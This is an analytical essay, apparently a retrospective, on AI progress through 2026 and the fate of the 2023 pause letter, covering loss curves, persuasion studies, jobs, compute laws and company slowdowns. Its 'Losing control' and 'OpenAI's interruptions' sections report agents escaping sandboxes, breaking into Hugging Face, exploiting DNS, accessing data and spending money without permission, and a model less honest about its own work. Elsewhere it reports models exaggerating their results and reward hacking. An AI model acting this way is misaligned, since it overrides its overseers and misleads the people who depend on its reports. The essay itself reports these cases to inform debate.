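OpenAI acknowledged that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and we also doubt that the sample's size explains the shape. Every model faced the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would raise or lower all the losses together and would be unlikely to produce a sudden fall among the newest models.

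A more serious problem is that the sample consists entirely of code. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training text among the things developers adjust. If OpenAI put more code into its 2026 training runs, the loss on code would fall even if the models got no better at predicting anything else. The new results in mathematics suggest that the improvement was broader, but those models also had more reinforcement learning. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing losses on other kinds of text.

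Anthropic responded on 4 December 2026 with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling law paper, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage explains, so readers can compare how quickly the two curves fall but can't tell from them which company has the better base model.

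Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers can also change the loss figure by altering how they train the model or format the test. He wants to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The record supports his point about reinforcement learning. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's losses from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that AI was making almost no progress.

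### What changed in 2026

gw thinks the fall in OpenAI's loss has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI finally fixed its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had been saving up, and then made use of computing power it had not been able to use before. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which leaves time for another one before GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

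The recent fall in OpenAI's loss is compatible with a backlog. If OpenAI had kept cutting its loss by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, as it did in 2022 and early 2023, it would have reached about 0.6 by November 2026, well below the 0.732 of its best unreleased model. That pace would have been hard to sustain, though, since each further cut normally takes more compute than the last.

More compute probably does not explain all of the improvement. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute. GPT-4.5 gained less than the law predicts, which suggests the real figure would be far higher. Unless the tokenizer badly distorts the comparison, OpenAI must also have improved its methods or data. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate these causes, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

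AI may also have begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that it expected to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of its researchers said key ideas in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said a new algorithm had worked only after Codex suggested changes.

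This could explain part of the improvement later in the year, but it doesn't explain the start of it well. The loss began falling quickly in about February, so OpenAI must have done the research behind that drop in 2025 or earlier, when its agents were much less capable. The backlog explains the first drop better.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study the same question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers thought help from AI was probably an important reason but could not rule out others.

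Outsiders can't check this properly. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Pachocki expects research on AI itself to follow the same path as mathematics, with an "avalanche" of discoveries in about 2027. He didn't say what would count as an avalanche, so the forecast is hard to judge. He also suggested that new abilities might appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though nobody knows what they would be. At the rate METR found, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months.

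If OpenAI has mostly been working through a backlog, its models' loss should fall more slowly in 2027, because it can apply two years of saved-up improvements only once. If AI is now doing a substantial part of the research, the loss should keep falling at the current rate or faster.

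## Had the dangers named in 2023 appeared by 2026?

The pause letter asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all their jobs, outsmart them and take control of civilisation. None of that had happened by December 2026. But AI had beaten experts at persuasion in controlled experiments and proved theorems that no person could. AI agents had also repeatedly interfered with other organisations' computers without permission. The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed.

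### Propaganda

By the end of 2025, researchers had good evidence that chatbots could change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the average change at about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from it, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. In American election experiments, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

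These studies didn't show whether AI was better at this than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

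| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to make the debaters as strong as possible. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

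AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

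That last result is close to the fear expressed in the pause letter, but developers have some control over it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

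AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. But five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable in a follow-up after about four and a half months.

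In all these experiments, people had agreed to sit through a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

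Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Most people probably don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version may have had few chances to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

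One point could still matter if it applied to votes. If 1% of voters switched sides, the margin between two candidates would change by two points, enough to decide a close election. But the experiment measured opinion on one policy, and people's choice of candidate may be harder to change.

There is little sign outside experiments that AI has changed many people's minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people texted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

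The comparison with the polls is weak evidence, since many other things affect polling errors, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations described reached many real people, but a more successful operation might have gone undetected. The response rate is stronger evidence, because a chatbot can't persuade people who don't answer it.

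In October 2023, Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. His prediction was right for text conversations. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2023 that disinformation is harder to distribute than to produce. Their argument has also held up, and it explains more of what happened than Altman's prediction does.

### Jobs

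The employment studies of 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average. The study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%.

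*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from America's largest payroll company and found a much larger effect on workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones since companies began using generative AI widely. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them with their work.

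Both findings could be right, because the Danish data ended in 2024 and averaged over workers of all ages, while the American data ran to mid-2025. A company that needs fewer people will often stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so young workers would feel the effect first. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen sharply since, which could also have reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks to a whole company but not for shocks that affect only its junior programmers.

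Any effect of AI on the whole labour market was too small to separate from other causes. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in March 2023 to 4.4% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a noticeable rise but far short of the automation of all jobs.

Productivity findings differ even more, mostly because the studies covered different work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterward they thought it had made them 20% faster.

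That trial is now out of date. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, it thought developers had probably become faster with AI, but did not trust its own estimate because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This would have removed some of the tasks where AI helped most.

The best evidence from employers comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues published in February 2026. About 70% of the firms they surveyed in four countries used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They had no special knowledge of what AI would be able to do, and they made this forecast before most of the progress of 2026.

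Political campaigning shows how AI can do a job without replacing anyone, even when it is cheaper. Simon cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using chatbots to reach far more voters than their staff and volunteers could. One of the candidates, Ace Parsi, personally opposed AI and wanted to restrict new data centres.

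### Being outsmarted

In parts of mathematics, AI has outsmarted everyone. Its 2026 proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis went beyond anything people had managed.

The ability to do AI research matters more to the letter's question about minds that might replace people, because an AI that could invent better ways to train AI might improve its successors without human help. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to find a training method as good as one that researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent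 one.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access so the models could not borrow from other people's work. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked best all resembled published ones. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project called CRUX, in which agents wrote papers on research questions that the human authors had not yet published. The agents could do the engineering, but the human authors rejected the agents' papers.

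At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the Riemann hypothesis. Software can check proofs, which makes them easier to train for, but that can't be the whole explanation, because software can also measure whether a training method lowers a model's loss. We suspect the cost and noise of the experiments matter too. A model can cheaply try thousands of steps in a proof and find out for certain whether each is valid, whereas a training experiment takes time and money, and its result may be due to chance. Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

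AI already does much of the routine work at AI companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model post-trained another from fairly vague instructions. In June, Anthropic said that humans made under 10% of the decisions about a project's direction in the incremental work between major advances. It also said that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not been achieved but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

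OpenAI reached a similar view of its own models that summer. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the three models at the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, although it treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. All the models judged or tested here date from mid-2026 or earlier, except the two that had already been exposed to Epoch AI's answer. Companies have since released better models, so the tests may already understate what AI can do.

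### Losing control

At the end of 2025, most of the public evidence that AI might escape human control came from tests and from chatbots that misled their users. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AIs were telling lies they almost certainly knew to be lies. In 2026, AI agents began to affect people who had never agreed to use them.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both agents wrote in their reasoning that the action might be wrong before going ahead with it.

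An earlier episode became public only because outsiders found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' site that people had almost stopped using. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists similar behaviour by its Claude models, some of it on American government websites. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports, for example, that one model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic described the effects as "minimal" and the cases as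 much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

The reported harm was mostly unauthorised access, wasted time and a small amount of someone else's money. The agents were trying to finish the tasks they had been given and don't seem to have been seeking power. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training probably taught them to cheat. If the software that scores an agent's work doesn't detect a cheat, it rewards the agent, which then becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital data case fits this explanation, because the AI that graded the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct.

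OpenAI's remedies suggest that it accepts at least part of this account. It improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic also restricted internet access in testing. Restricting access should prevent many similar incidents during tests, but it isn't a remedy for agents in ordinary use, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

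The number of incidents doesn't show how common this behaviour is. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. But nobody has published the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, and a company that searches harder will find more cases. Delays in detection are more informative. OpenAI's agent spent the cryptocurrency in June and the company didn't find out until September, so it could not have corrected the problem for about three months.

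### Early warnings or ordinary harms?

One reading of this record is that the warnings of 2023 were early but sound. The letter expressed concern about the direction of AI, and in less than four years several of its hypothetical questions became practical ones. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz calls models circumventing their instructions to complete a task "the most classic alignment failure of all" and complains that people have become numb to it. On this reading, the harm has been small because the agents were not yet very capable and the tasks were minor, and a much more capable agent with the same habits could do far more damage.

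The other reading is that these harms are ordinary and that societies can manage them as they manage the harms of other technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still be important. They see AI as a tool people can remain in control of rather than something like a new species.

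In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the view after that year's advances. They now call advanced AI "transformative" and want evidence on the prospects of AI self-improvement. But they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. They regard training AI to behave well as one defence among many, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

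The evidence on persuasion and jobs favours this second reading. Although AI became extremely persuasive, voters ignored its texts. Most firms adopted AI and noticed no effect on productivity. In both cases, human attention or habits limited the effect of what AI could do.

The evidence on agents is harder to explain on this reading. OpenAI's agents reached a government website without anyone outside the company having to adopt anything. Slow organisational change limits how quickly a hospital or law firm can use AI, but it doesn't protect them from an agent someone else is running. A defender of the second reading can reply that the companies found the problems, told the affected parties and changed their procedures, which is how industries normally learn from accidents. That is true, though outsiders had to discover the wiki posts first.

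The two readings lead to different expectations about the next few years:

| Subject | Would favour "early but sound" | Would favour "ordinary and manageable" |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | AI shifts an election or a policy by more than normal campaigning does | Better models still can't get voters' attention outside experiments |
| Jobs | Employment falls across age groups in exposed occupations, and those workers don't find other work | The fall stays among young workers or reverses, as new kinds of work appear |
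| Being outsmarted | Models invent training methods that beat the best human ones | Models keep speeding up routine research but depend on people for new ideas |
| Losing control | More capable agents overstep as often as before, and do more harm each time | Serious incidents per task fall as developers fix their training |

The last row would be the most informative, and companies already have much of the evidence for it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI admitting that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. If developers published how many tasks their agents attempted, how often the agents overstepped and how long each case took to discover, outsiders could see whether control was improving faster than the agents' abilities.

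## Was training ever paused?

No AI company announced a pause in response to the March 2023 letter. The first known interruptions came in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer and for 11 days in September, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Neither company cited the letter as a reason, and no interruption covered the whole industry.

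### After the letter

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that a "race to the bottom" kept executives from halting their work. He had not expected them to halt it. He thought many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of sounding like luddites. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he considered the letter a success even without a pause because it had helped make such worries respectable. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, noted that companies and consumers had adopted AI faster since the letter.

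Tegmark's account is believable because almost none of the early signers whom Struckman and Kupiec studied had expected a pause either. Without that evidence, his account would be easier to doubt, since organisers who miss their stated goal often say afterward that they really wanted attention.

In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own review a year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote that companies had if anything sped up, and pointed to their spending on infrastructure for training larger models. He welcomed new government action in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but thought the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned". He also complained that even careful companies meant to keep experimenting until the results were "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider a pause, which turned out to be a fairly good description of what OpenAI did in 2026.

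### Compute limits in law

Governments did adopt the idea of a training-compute threshold. They required developers who crossed it to report to them, but did not prohibit anyone from crossing it.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

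The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

Epoch AI's compute estimates, with the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, show which models would have been covered:

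| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Above the American line? | Above the European line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Probably not | Yes |

DeepSeek-R1 was below both limits, although it scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 was probably below the American limit too. Better training methods had made fixed limits like these less effective, as Yudkowsky had expected.

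GPT-4.5 is the likeliest case of a training run that the American order covered. With 63,000 chips each doing $3 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, OpenAI would have reached $10^{26}$ after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{63{,}000 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times 86{,}400} \approx 61 \text{ days.}$$

If the run began in May 2024, it crossed the reporting threshold that summer, while the order was in force. OpenAI would have had to report the run but could have continued it.

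We know of no training run that either law stopped. Neither required a developer to get permission before training. The Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market, and that possibility might discourage a company from training a model. But a company that dropped a run for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

In June 2026, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). These restrictions affected sales, not training. At the end of November, AI legislation in Congress had "largely stalled", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though the Democrats have shown more interest in it and will control both chambers from January.

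### From a pause to "pacing"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signers included Bengio, Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter.

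The call to ban superintelligence cited leading companies' openly stated aim of building it within ten years. The developers' own stated goals were a firmer basis than the exam scores behind the 2023 letter. The request was narrower than the letter because it would have let companies keep training models far stronger than GPT-4, but broader because the ban had no end date. Like the letter, it did not explain how a developer would know in advance that a training run would cross the line.

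Two more appeals followed in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wanted to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

The other appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed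 to set the pace deliberately.

CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* made the statement sound stronger than it was. The signers wanted the ability to slow down, and many may have thought it was too early to use it. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

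| Call | Request | Premise about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing stronger than GPT-4 for six months | AI was becoming "human-competitive" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Companies aimed to build it within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | It would otherwise arrive before the world was ready |
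| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow AI research | Companies might soon automate that research |

Ng's objection that AGI was too far away for six months to matter is now a weak reply to researchers who think AI is about to take over their jobs. These researchers have a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful, but they also see unreleased models and internal results. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and still found the recent pace "a shock".

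The AI Futures Project disagrees that the tools are missing. It thinks the American government could make its companies pace development "with essentially no further preparation". That might be enough to slow American companies, but the employees wanted an international system, which would also need a way to check what companies in China were doing.

### Would extra time have been useful in 2023?

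On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, though Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for asking now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

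He still thought slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

This is a reasonable argument about technical research, and the case for a surgical pause rests on the same idea. It is much weaker when applied to the governance work the letter also called for. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world lacked the governance tools to set AI's pace. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and work on arranging that could have begun without a model stronger than GPT-4.

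But governments and companies could have done this work without a pause, and they had more than three years to do it. Six extra months in 2023 probably would not have been enough.

### OpenAI's interruptions

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had slowed its work on new models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July attack and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules.

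The attack began during an internal test of hacking skills. An unreleased system got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to find out. Pachocki admitted that the company had underestimated the system and had not applied its monitoring tools, which could have helped, to this test.

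News reports differed on how much training OpenAI had paused. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in "frontier training efforts", while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) was more careful. 刘 (2026) gave the most exact account in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. By 18 August it had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Altman still expected the next release soon, but thought the interruption would delay later ones.

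OpenAI used the time partly to build a monitoring system that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the compute used by the monitored model activity.

Some readers suspected a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders had little way to tell. OpenAI's finances don't settle the question. Its investors were already unhappy that revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so stopping was risky, but a company that is falling behind also has more reason to want a good excuse. However, the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and OpenAI had just failed to notice the attack for a week, so it had an obvious reason to stop and fix its monitoring.

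The new safeguards soon failed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported another escape in September, in which experimental models exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to reach outside services. OpenAI resumed training in offline environments on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

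The two interruptions lasted about 25 days in total, although the largest run was held up for longer. The 2023 letter had asked every major developer to pause for six months.

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services that might be unsafe.

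This decision concerned a model OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model. Still, OpenAI gave up a finished product, whereas the usual worry in 2023 was that competition would make companies release whatever they had.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, by contrast, delayed training when nothing had gone wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes a delay of "at least six weeks". Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race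 where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

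Amodei does not consider this a pause in AI development, and he still calls such a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic is continuing its other research. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to check whether the delay is real.

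Many people who worry about AI consider the delay far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

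### What six weeks buys

Lifland reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to even better AI. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because the model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can still find better training methods during the six weeks, for use in the run that starts in January. The company can also keep improving its current models through post-training.

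The same project expects a larger effect from a rule that Amodei announced in that essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The rule is an experiment and applies only to Anthropic, but Amodei would like a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
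|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new model and directly interrupts the process by which AI improves AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) ran the project's model separately and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It points out that neither version comes close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed. Even if all useful research stopped during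 each wait, the waits would add only 84 days.

Lifland, Gould and Bostock all relied on the same model, so their results don't independently confirm one another. The model depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR's staff had trouble working out even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

The two-to-three-day figure also measures only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic still gets six weeks to improve its security before it has a more valuable model to protect. If the 100 staff who changed jobs use that time well, the delay could reduce the risk by more than those two to three days would alone, though nobody has estimated that extra benefit.

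### Did the 2023 letter matter?

The pause letter's best claim to success is in politics. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament, several of whom were working on the AI Act, wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message, though they found parts of it too alarming. They wanted rules for very powerful AI. Their statement is more direct evidence of the letter's influence than the timing of new laws, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried politicians anyway and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before the letter.

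The argument that the letter did harm is mostly speculative. The letter may have used up attention on a pause that almost nobody expected, or made the idea seem foolish by proposing it too early. Amodei does avoid the word "pause" and looks back on the 2023 proposal as a mistake. But the letter can't have done much lasting damage, because by September 2026 the heads of four leading developers had publicly supported slowing down.

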